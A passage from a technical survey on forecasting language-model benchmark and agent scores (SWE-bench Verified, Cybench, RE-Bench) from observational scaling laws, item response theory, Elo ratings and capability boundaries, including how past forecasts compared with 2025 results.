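*Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of several architectures, found that learning curves rose and then levelled off under GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models. According to the paper, similar-sized models from different families can be expected to perform comparably. Forecasting would be easy if this held widely, but it is hard to reconcile with the GSM8K results above, where predictions of chain-of-thought scores from parameter counts were off by 44 points. RL might narrow the differences between families, or the models in the study might have been alike to begin with.

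*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that curves based on the logarithm of compute closely approximate the course of RL training, but only over a local range. The theoretical argument assumes a phase of training in which the model already carries out each reasoning strategy as well as it ever will, and further training only changes how often it picks a valid one. A slope measured in that phase may not extrapolate to earlier or later training.

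### Fits of test-time compute across models

Researchers have made more progress in comparing models by test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no universal scaling law for it, because the techniques work differently and their benefit depends on question difficulty, the accuracy of any feedback and the sampling settings.

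The closest equivalent to an observational fit comes from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. They used 12 language models and 120 questions from four benchmarks, with up to 2,500 samples per question. Their method applies item response theory to the chance that one sampled answer is correct:

p = σ(d · (θ − z))

Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If p is the probability that a single sample is correct, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over all the questions gives the benchmark's pass@k score.

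If p is 5%, ten samples include a right answer 40% of the time, and a hundred include one 99% of the time. Because all the models share question parameters, a researcher can estimate a new model's ability from relatively few questions and then calculate its score for any number of samples. For 12 models and 120 questions, the method replaces 1,440 success rates with 240 question parameters and 48 abilities, one for each model on each benchmark. Truong and colleagues describe their evidence on test-time scaling as preliminary, and 12 models are few for testing whether one set of question parameters suits every developer's models.

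The calculation requires the success rate on each question, not just the average. If every question has a success rate of 10%, pass@10 is 65%. If half the questions have a rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 0%, the average is still 10% but pass@10 is only 45%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) makes the same point and models the success rates with a beta distribution to predict pass@k from the numbers of parameters, training tokens and samples. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), predictions of pass@k from pretraining compute were useful when the models used for the fit were within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute, but unreliable when only smaller models were available.

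None of these results applies directly to self-consistency, because pass@k counts a question as solved if any sample is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, then with more samples pass@k approaches 100%, while the majority vote becomes almost certain to be wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) predicts the accuracy of majority voting by estimating the probability of each answer from a few samples and calculating the result of a larger vote. This method needs samples from the model itself, so it cannot forecast the gain for a model that does not exist yet.

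For long reasoning, the natural measure of test-time compute is the number of tokens a model may use. An observational law could include it by adding a term to the weighted sum:

logit(Y) = βᵀS + α + δ · log T

where T is the token limit and δ the gain per unit of log T. This assumes that extra tokens help every model at the same rate. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the curves of score against token budget shifted upwards over time and the largest useful budget grew, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. A single δ would therefore need testing across models before anyone relied on it, and the formula would also need a limit beyond which more tokens stop helping.

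## Predicting agent performance from simpler measures

A language model agent works through a task by repeatedly running a command or using some other tool, receiving the result, and choosing its next action based on it. This differs from reasoning step by step before answering, which still produces a single reply. Software called a scaffold connects the model to its tools, passes the results back, and limits how long the agent can continue. An agent benchmark therefore measures the model and scaffold together, while a question-answering test mostly measures the model.

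SWE-bench Verified, a widely used agent benchmark, consists of 500 problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and must find the cause and change the code. Hidden tests then check the result. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* describes the simple scaffold used in the research organisation's own runs, a loop in which the model takes one action, sees the output and learns how much of its token budget remains.

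Small errors matter more in long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and any error ruins it, a model with 95% accuracy per step will finish 36% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy per step will finish 82% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, but that is a separate skill that tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag don't measure.

Agent benchmarks are also expensive. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $1.19 per task on SWE-bench Verified and $0.006 per question on MMLU. At that rate, a full run of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $600 for one model and one scaffold, so a reliable prediction from cheaper tests would be useful.

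### The 2024 test on AgentBench and AgentBoard

Ruan and colleagues tested whether seven standard benchmarks could predict models' overall scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They took the agent scores from the public leaderboards, using as many of the 27 instruction-tuned models from their PCA as each leaderboard covered.

The researchers had no compute figures for the closed models, so they could not use their usual compute cutoff and instead held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark. The test models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The curves predicted their scores accurately, even though the models used to fit the curves scored more than 10% lower.

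The next table shows the weights that the fitted curves give to each standard benchmark, with all scores measured from 0 to 1.

| Predictor benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| ARC-C | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K | −0.42 | 2.28 |

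HumanEval has the largest weight for both AgentBench and AgentBoard. The other weights are less consistent. MMLU has almost as much weight as HumanEval for AgentBench but practically none for AgentBoard, and GSM8K shows the opposite pattern.

Despite its large weight, HumanEval doesn't explain every difference between models. GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 10 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 on MMLU, so MMLU contributes more to the gap between their predicted AgentBench scores (0.38 logits against 0.26). GPT-4 leads the chat version of Llama-2 70B by 55 points on HumanEval, which contributes 1.46 logits to the gap, while MMLU contributes 0.54. HumanEval thus mainly separates the best closed models from open chat models. Those two groups also differed in many other ways, so the weight doesn't show that programming skill causes good agent performance.

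Testing the method on one or two models can reveal a large failure, such as a curve that levels off far below GPT-4's real score, but it cannot establish the method's typical error. If the errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single prediction would still fall within 3 points of the true score about 24% of the time. A second test model helps less than it seems to, because both predictions come from the same curve and will tend to miss in the same direction.

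Errors in the capability scores also affect AgentBench predictions less because the AgentBench curve rises slowly. Ten times as much Llama-2-Chat-equivalent compute multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, compared with 7.7 for chain-of-thought on GSM8K. If the capability scores misestimate a model's equivalent compute by a factor of two, the predicted AgentBench score changes by at most 8 points. The same error could change the prediction for three-digit subtraction, which has a much steeper curve, by almost 40 points.

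The researchers also tried an 80/20 split on AgentBench, which leaves fewer strong models for the fit. The curve followed the general trend but somewhat underestimated the test models' performance. This test is more informative because it covers more models, though still no more than five or six. The underestimate suggests that the accurate predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 depended partly on having fairly strong models in the training set.

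Choosing test models by their agent scores may also have contributed to the underestimate. Chance affects every score, and it has usually raised the scores of models at the top of a ranking. Even a correct curve would therefore slightly underestimate their scores on average.

### Predictions for newer agents

Later studies disagree about how well general scores predict agent performance. *APTBench* (2025) compares base models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test EvalPlus with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on agent benchmarks. These include Terminal-Bench, where agents work on a command line, and τ²-Bench, where they act as customer service staff. It concludes that general scores do not predict agent performance well.

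This result is compatible with Ruan and colleagues' 2024 result. The models in *APTBench* had similar general scores, so small measurement errors could easily change their order. The models in the 2024 agent experiment ranged from 26% to 86% on MMLU, and almost any sensible predictor would separate the ends of that range. *APTBench* also uses a base model's scores to predict those of its instruction-tuned version, so any effect of post-training on agent skills adds to the error. Ruan and colleagues took both sets of scores from instruction-tuned models.

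Song and colleagues obtained better predictions by choosing individual test questions instead of using whole benchmark scores. They had 14 models, 19 cheap benchmarks and four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, which tests general assistants. For each agent benchmark, their method selects questions in two ways:

1. It looks for questions on which the models' results rank them in nearly the same order as the agent benchmark does.
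2. It multiplies that rank correlation by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results. Singular value decomposition, a technique closely related to PCA, supplies this measure.

A linear regression then predicts the agent score from a model's results on the selected questions. To account for noise in the agent scores, the researchers repeatedly resampled the agent tasks and fitted the regression to all the resulting averages. With 100 questions, the average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. Running the questions cost less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation.

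With so few models, many questions will correlate with agent scores by chance. The simpler benchmarks contain almost 60,000 questions. If all their results were random, about 600 would still have a rank correlation beyond ±0.7 with the agent scores of 13 models. Song and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the other 13. The low error is therefore evidence that the selected questions help predict agent performance. But most of the left-out models have both weaker and stronger models in the training set, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method extrapolates to a model better than all the others.

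Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, used a stricter test on 15 models from eight families. They left out one whole family at a time, so no model's performance was predicted using data from others in its family. They used seven scores from tests outside the agent environment, covering skills such as knowledge, reasoning and finding information in long texts. From these, they predicted seven aspects of agent behaviour on the banking tasks of τ²-Bench, such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors.

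They measured success with

Q² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the training average)

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average of the training models. Q² was positive for all seven aspects, so the general scores carried some information about each. But even a slight improvement makes Q² positive, and models with similar general scores often behaved quite differently. The table compares two such models.

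| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 88.1 | 91.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| Understanding long documents | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| Finding information in long texts | 94.2 | 84.7 |
| Planning as an agent | 84.1 | 70.4 |
| Choosing actions as an agent | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| Knowing when to stop as an agent | 44.7 | 31.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores better on three of the four general tests but 13 to 14 points lower on each of the three agent measures. Guo and colleagues found that it generally did worse than its general scores predicted, while the Claude models tended to do better. If training for agent work affects agent skills more than general test scores, one would expect a pattern like this across a whole family. The pattern also conflicts with the second premise of the observational method, that a model's family makes no difference once its capability scores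 are known. However, the sample covers only one kind of agent task, and its seven general scores include no programming test.

Adding the measures of agent behaviour substantially improved predictions of the final task score. These measures can help diagnose why an agent fails, but they don't save money, because they come from the same agent runs as the final score.

### Six routes to a forecast

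All of these predictions require a finished model. Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the best agents of the future, so they needed an input that they could know in advance. They considered two, training compute and release date, and compared three ways of getting from each to a benchmark score:

- directly, with a sigmoid in compute or date
- through PC-1, with a straight line from compute or date to PC-1 and a sigmoid from PC-1 to the score
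- through Chatbot Arena Elo, with a straight line to the Elo rating and a sigmoid from there to the score

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Elo ratings, which originated in chess, summarise these votes. If model A has a rating d points above model B's, the formula for the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

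A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

Their backtest fitted curves to earlier models and used the curves to predict later models' scores on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. It covered Elo and release date as well as PC-1 and compute. The first four rows of the table compare these measures as predictors of the benchmark score (from 0 to 1), and the last two give the error of a complete route that starts from the release date.

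| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Measured PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Measured Elo | 0.080 |
| Compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |
| Release date, through PC-1 | 0.082 |
| Release date, through Elo | 0.095 |

Release date is a poor predictor of performance for models in general because developers release small and large models together. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B came out on the same day, but they score 66% and 79% on MMLU. Date is more useful for forecasting the performance of the best model available at a given time.

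It may seem odd that going through PC-1 or Elo should help at all. If PC-1 = a + b · date and the score is σ(c + d · PC-1), then

score = σ((c + da) + db · date)

The two-step route also gives a sigmoid in the release date, as the direct route does, so the intermediate Elo step can help only by changing which data determine the curve. Many models have a release date and an Elo rating but no score on a given agent benchmark. The two-step route can use these models to estimate how fast the best models improve, and it needs agent scores only for the step from Elo to the benchmark.

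For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict agent performance, although predicting through PC-1 had a lower error. Calculating PC-1 requires each model's scores on the same benchmarks, preferably with comparable prompts, whereas release dates and Elo ratings are public for most leading models.

The drawback of this choice is that Elo measures what people like in a chat. In the ratings that Ruan and colleagues collected in February 2024, Vicuna-33B had 1093 points and DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat 1082, but they scored 21% and 70% on HumanEval, respectively. Claude 1.3 had a higher rating than Claude 2, although Claude 2 did better on both MMLU and HumanEval. These mismatches make Elo a doubtful proxy for the ability to repair software. The backtest could not show how well Elo predicts that ability, because none of its six benchmarks tests agents.

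### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts, from February 2025, cover SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a solution by human experts.

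For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for a simple scaffold and another for the best scaffolds. The forecasts differ in elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model through better prompts, tools and scaffolds. The simple-scaffold forecast for SWE-bench Verified used 17 models that the researchers tested with their own scaffold, while the other used the highest publicly reported scores. They made only a simple-scaffold forecast for RE-Bench because it had no public results with strong elicitation.

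Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffolds | Survey median | Best result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
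| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasts for the best scaffolds are the right ones to compare with the best published scores. They were 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. On average, these errors are somewhat larger than the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points, but two results are too few to show that the method works worse for agents. The survey respondents missed in the same directions by slightly more on these two benchmarks, but came much closer on RE-Bench.

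Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach higher thresholds. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Threshold | Best scaffolds | Simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | January 2028 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | June 2027 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | none | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

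The intervals come from bootstrapping, or refitting the curves to thousands of random resamples of the data. They therefore reflect the uncertainty from having few models, but not the chance that a new training method changes the trend.

### Scoring SWE-bench Verified

The simple-scaffold forecast is harder to check because the result must come from a similar scaffold. On a leaderboard where agents have only a command line, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9%, according to Epoch AI. That exceeds the 54% forecast for the best models in January 2026, even though GPT-5 mini is a smaller relative of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The scaffolds are not identical, but the forecast was probably too low. GPT-5 mini also reasons at length before acting, and the forecast explicitly excluded the benefit of such extra computation.

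Scores may not be comparable even when they share a benchmark name and come from similar scaffolds. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, and scores improved significantly when it retested key models. A difference between a score from before that date and one from after it therefore can't be attributed to the models alone.

The number of problems varies too. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, because some problems don't run reliably on every system. A score of 75% on 477 problems could be from 71.5% to 76.2% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would solve. The real difference is probably small, since GPT-5 mini's score changed by only 0.1 points when Epoch AI recalculated it without the 16 excluded problems.

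More seriously, the benchmark itself is flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4%).

Many of the tests required details missing from the problem description. One test, for example, imported a function with a particular name, so a working solution failed if it used a different name. If the 82 faulty problems were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below the forecast of 87%.

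But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible, apparently because the model had seen the answers. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, so the size and direction of the forecast's error are weak evidence of how well the method predicts programming ability.

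The same applies to the forecast that agents would reach 90% around March 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the central date looked too early, though the forecast's interval runs to September 2027. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommends that others stop too. A later score above 90% could reflect exposure to the solutions as much as better programming.

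### Scoring Cybench and RE-Bench

The 82% on Cybench comes from the unguided setting, in which the agent must complete each task without a list of intermediate steps. The forecast of 66% for the best scaffolds was too low. The best score rose 47 points in about a year, from 35% at the time of the survey. At the end of 2025 it was 8 points short of 90%, so the forecast date of December 2026 for reaching 90% already looked late.

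On RE-Bench, the score of 1.13 is far above the forecast of 0.73 and passes the expert level about a year before the central forecast date of December 2026. It still falls inside the very wide confidence interval. The comparison is weaker because the score may reflect more elicitation than the forecast assumed and covers only five of the seven tasks.

The missing tasks could change the conclusion about the threshold, but not the one about the January forecast. If Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 1.13, had scored 0 on both missing tasks, its average over all seven would be 0.81, still above the forecast of 0.73. It would need to average about 0.68 on those two tasks to reach the threshold of 1.0. Other models might also have done better. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had no published RE-Bench results at the time.

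### Elicitation, reasoning models and a moving scale

The forecasts imply that better elicitation can improve performance as much as nearly two years of progress in models. On SWE-bench Verified, the simple scaffold is forecast to reach 90% in January 2028, 22 months after the best scaffolds. On Cybench the delay is only six months. Pimpale and colleagues suggested that it was shorter because few people had tried to optimise agents for Cybench. If so, the forecast for the best scaffolds partly assumed that few people would try in future, and some of the unexpected progress may be due to people putting in more effort.

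An observational fit could represent elicitation by adding a term for the scaffold:

logit(score) = c + d · Elo + e(scaffold)

Here e(scaffold) is the advantage of one scaffold over another. Estimating it requires testing the same models with several scaffolds. Public records rarely include such tests, because developers usually report a new model with the newest scaffold. A curve fitted to the highest reported scores therefore counts improvements in scaffolds as improvements in models, and its extrapolations will be accurate only if both continue to improve together. The formula also assumes that a scaffold raises every model's score by the same amount in logits, which may be false when developers train a model to use particular tools.

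Reasoning models add another source of error. Apart from one result with OpenAI's o1, the forecasts relied on models that didn't spend extra computation on reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecasts did not account for recent advances in reasoning models, and some of them thought the estimates were too conservative. They also expected reinforcement learning on agent tasks to help models use the extra computation better.

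The underestimates on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with that warning, but they do not show which step of the forecast failed. The best models' Elo ratings may have risen faster than the straight line predicted, which would fit the general acceleration since 2024. Or models trained on agent tasks may do better on them than older models with the same Elo, which would shift the curve from Elo to agent scores.

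A researcher could separate these explanations by putting the actual Elo ratings from January 2026 into the old curve. If the curve then predicted the agent scores correctly, the error came from the Elo forecast. If its predictions were still too low, the relation between Elo and agent performance had changed.

This check works only if a rating means the same thing in both years. Elo determines only the differences between models' ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating would leave every predicted vote unchanged, but the old curve would predict higher agent scores for all the models. The differences can also change if voters start asking harder questions or preferring a different style of answer. It would be safer to take the ratings of old and new models from the same day's table, refit the curve to the old models using those ratings, and apply it to the new ones.

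## Testing predictions on models released later

To test a prediction, researchers leave some models out of the fit and compare their real scores with the predicted ones. Success proves little if those models closely resemble the ones in the fit, and much more if they did not yet exist when the researchers settled on a curve. The usual tests, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, are:

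1. A random holdout, in which chance decides which models to leave out. Success shows that the curve can fill gaps among models of a familiar kind.
2. A holdout of strong models, with a curve fitted to weaker ones. Success shows that the trend continues upwards, at least among models of the same period.
3. A holdout of new models, with a curve fitted to older ones. Success shows that changes in training methods have not broken the relationship.
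4. A prediction published before the test models come out. Success then can't be due to researchers adjusting the method until it suited the test models.

The order is only rough, because most new models don't score higher than every earlier model. A small model released this month may score lower than a large one from last year, in which case predicting its score requires no extrapolation.

### How near-copies weaken a random holdout

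Alibaba's Qwen-72B and Qwen1.5-72B have the same estimated training compute. In Ruan and colleagues' collection, their scores differ by less than one percentage point on each of MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag, Winogrande and XWinograd. Suppose a researcher holds out Qwen-72B and predicts its TruthfulQA score, which is 60.2%. Without fitting a curve, the researcher could copy the score of the model in the training set with the most similar results on those five benchmarks. That model would be Qwen1.5-72B, giving a prediction of 59.6%.

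If the researcher also leaves out every other Qwen and Qwen1.5 model, the most similar remaining model is Yi-34B, and the rule predicts 56.2%, which raises the error from 0.6 points to 4.0. Only the larger error indicates how the rule would perform on a new family.

Leaderboards contain far more duplication. The data in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* include 633 post-trained versions of Llama-3 8B. If a random fifth of them were held out, the training set would still contain about 500 models built on the same base.

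Researchers can prevent this by removing the relatives. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) kept only one configuration of each model, since near-duplicates would have made prediction trivially easy. Cai and colleagues removed every relative of the same size as the test model. For example, to predict the instruction-tuned Llama-3 70B, they left out the base Llama-3 70B and everything derived from it.

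Cai and colleagues held out only the larger models of each test family, so they tested whether a large model's scores can be predicted from smaller models in the same family. Nearly all of their 95% intervals contained the actual scores of the ten held-out models. This is encouraging, but a very wide interval would also contain the score, and the widths varied substantially between benchmarks.

### From weaker models to stronger ones

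Methods that do well on a random holdout can do badly when they have to predict strong models from weak ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from a tenth of its questions. Most of them use other models' results to decide which questions to ask and how to weight the answers. In one experiment, those other models came from the weakest 50% or 70%, and the test models from the strongest 30%. All but one of these methods then did worse than averaging the model's scores on a random sample of questions.

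The observational method predicts scores on a different benchmark rather than the rest of the same one, but it runs the same risk, because a relationship found among weak models may reflect what those models have in common and may not hold for stronger ones.

Most of Ruan and colleagues' tests were of this kind. In an additional check on three of the "emergent" tasks, they chose a separate compute cutoff for each task, as low as 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a tenth of the default, and found the predictions still reasonable. Choosing a cutoff separately for each task leaves room to pick one that happens to work, so a curve published in advance is stronger evidence.

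### The curves published in May 2024

When Ruan and colleagues released their paper in May 2024, they preregistered their predictions by publishing the fitted formulas before the test data existed. They promised to check the formulas against new models four months later. By 1 September 2024, they had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2, DeepSeek V2, Jamba and Yi-1.5.

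The largest Llama model, Llama-3.1-405B, extended the test well beyond the original range of compute. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama-3, its training used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than 400 times the default cutoff and nearly six times the compute used for Llama-3 70B, the model with the most known training compute in the original test.

These predictions were conditional. In May, the researchers predicted only how Llama-3.1-405B's score on one task would relate to its scores on others, not how good the model would be. For the agent forecasts in the previous section, Pimpale and colleagues also had to predict the inputs.

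Ruan and colleagues report that the curves extrapolated accurately to the new models, including Llama-3.1-405B, on the four main BIG-Bench tasks. But some of these tasks are more informative than others. The next table shows the scores the preregistered curves give at three levels of Llama-2-equivalent compute.

| Task | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 89% | 99.9% | 100% |
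| Two-digit multiplication | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Word unscrambling | 11% | 47% | 87% |
| Persian QA | 2% | 19% | 70% |

The subtraction curve is flat by 10²⁴ FLOP and the multiplication curve is nearly flat, so for a very strong model, a correct prediction on these tasks confirms little more than that the model can do simple arithmetic. Persian QA is a much better test because its curve rises by 51 points between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, where a somewhat wrong slope would produce a large error.

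The preregistered curves for GSM8K also gave reasonable forecasts, except for plain prompting. Those predictions were "a bit off", though they followed the general trend and were better than predictions from compute. This error also affects the predicted gain from chain-of-thought. If the plain-prompting curve is 10 points too low and the chain-of-thought curve is right, the predicted gain is 10 points too high.

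The results make it less likely that the original predictions succeeded because of choices made after seeing the test data. The new models could not have influenced the choice to use three principal components.

The evidence covers only four months, though, which is little time for training methods to change. Prediction errors for models from the same family tend to go in the same direction, so 20 models from eight families provide fewer than 20 independent tests. All 20 came out before developers began releasing reasoning models in late 2024. The preregistered list included curves for AgentBench and AgentBoard, but the reported update covers only base models, so it doesn't test those curves. The paper's changelog records no further check after September 2024.

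A repeat of the test should use the formulas from the first version of the paper. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues fixed a minor issue, which slightly changed some of the results.

### New fits on harder benchmarks

The same update added three benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard. Ruan and colleagues fitted new curves for these, so the results are not preregistered. BIG-Bench Hard was also among the preregistered tasks, but they fitted the leaderboard version separately.

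The researchers left out IFEval and MUSR because the existing open models did too poorly on them, and MMLU-Pro because predicting it from MMLU would have been too easy. On the three remaining benchmarks, forecasts for larger models based on capability scores were reasonable, and they were more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

This is weaker evidence than the preregistered results because the researchers could see the data when they chose the benchmarks and cutoffs. The cutoffs are also unclear. The paper lists them as 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, all below the usual 84 × 10²¹, but says that harder tasks required larger cutoffs. The listed figures are probably ten times too small, which would make the real cutoffs double, triple and equal to the usual value.

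### A test on 27 newer models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a more recent test, using data that run to May 2026 and include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 2,604 published scores on 133 benchmarks for 84 models, at least 51 of which are reasoning models. More than three quarters of the table of models and benchmarks is empty because developers report different benchmarks, so the usual PCA on a fixed set of scores would not work.

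Their method, BenchPress, fills the gaps. It first converts percentage scores to logits and gives every benchmark the same average and spread. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

x(m,b) = average + a(m) + c(b) + u(m)ᵀv(b)

Here a(m) is how far the model's known scores lie above the overall average, and c(b) is the same measure for the benchmark's known scores. The vectors u(m) and v(b) have two numbers each and account for some models being better at some kinds of test than at others. Any set of known scores can serve as the input.

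To simulate a new release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models using a table of only the models released before it. When five of the new model's scores were also known, the median error was 4.83 points. The median error was about 4.6 points when they instead hid half of each model's scores at random.

The two results are close, even though the test on new models was harder because it excluded all later models and provided only five known scores, compared with about 15 for an average model in the random test. The relations between benchmarks therefore seem to have stayed fairly stable after reasoning models arrived, at least for typical scores.

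The median can hide large misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it because a few of them would have dominated the mean, but those misses may matter most to someone deciding whether to skip an evaluation. The method also cannot predict scores on a benchmark if no earlier model has been scored on it.

The test was not fully independent of the newer models either, because the researchers had picked BenchPress from 84 combinations of method and score transformation by comparing errors on the full table, which included those models. They did check one important choice, the number of factors, separately. When they learned the structure from older models alone, two factors still predicted newer models best on the logit scale.

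### Predicting the best models from compute

A developer planning a model knows its compute budget but not its benchmark scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate how high scores reach at a given level of compute, rather than predicting individual scores, because post-training varies so much. They call this upper limit the capability boundary and define it as the 98th percentile of scores among all post-trained models whose base model used that much compute.

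The boundary is a sigmoid function of compute:

q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log C)

The curve starts at y₀ and can rise by at most L. The slope b cannot be negative, so the curve never falls as compute grows. Unlike the curves in Ruan and colleagues' study, it can level off below a perfect score, because y₀ + L may be less than 1.

An ordinary fit minimises squared errors, which treats misses above and below the curve alike and produces an estimate of the average. To estimate a high percentile, Zhang and colleagues use the pinball loss, which treats them differently. If r is a model's score minus the boundary, the loss is

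- 0.98 · r when the model scores above the boundary
- 0.02 · |r| when it scores below

A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.098 to the total loss, while a model 10 points below adds only 0.002. This weighting places the curve at the 98th percentile. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and two of them are above the curve. Raising the curve by a tiny amount d reduces the loss by 0.98d for each of the two models above and increases it by 0.02d for each of the 98 below. Both changes total 1.96d, so moving the curve brings no improvement. The researchers use a slightly smoothed version of this loss, which is easier to minimise.

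### The average, the maximum and the 98th percentile

Averages would be misleading here because leaderboards contain many poor fine-tuned models, which lower the average without indicating what a base model could achieve with better post-training. A curve through the best score at each level of compute would have a different problem, since the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts.

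Suppose the scores at one level of compute follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of 10 models will score 7.7 points above the mean, the best of 100 will score 12.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will score 16.2 above. The 98th percentile is 10.3 points above the mean in all three cases. A curve through the maxima would therefore be higher for a more popular base model, even if that model were no more capable than the others.

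A single outlier can also determine the maximum. One post-trained version of Llama-3.2 1B scores 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best version scores 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but a real improvement in method would probably have appeared in other versions too.

A model picked at random from the sample has only a 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, so the definition doesn't support their description of it as a level that a competitive developer can reliably reach. A developer who made 50 independent versions of the same quality as the sample would have a 64% chance that at least one exceeded it. A skilled laboratory may do much better than the typical leaderboard entry, but the boundary alone doesn't show by how much.

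A curve like Ruan and colleagues' estimates the score to expect on a new task from a finished model whose benchmark scores are known. The boundary is more useful for a planned model with known compute, because it gives an optimistic estimate of what good post-training could achieve.

### What held from one period to the next

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For the main test, they divided the models on the leaderboard's second version into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next period.

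Besides the pinball loss, the researchers report the coverage error, which is the share of new models at or below the boundary minus the intended 98%. If only 94% are at or below it, the coverage error is −4 points, and 6% of the models score above the boundary instead of the intended 2%. They calculate coverage separately for several ranges of compute to see where the boundary is inaccurate.

The next table compares the sigmoid with three alternatives. It gives the pinball loss in thousandths and the size of the coverage error in percentage points, both averaged over six benchmarks and three tests.

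| Boundary | Loss, same period | Loss, next period | Coverage error, same period | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all compute | 5.35 | 6.23 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
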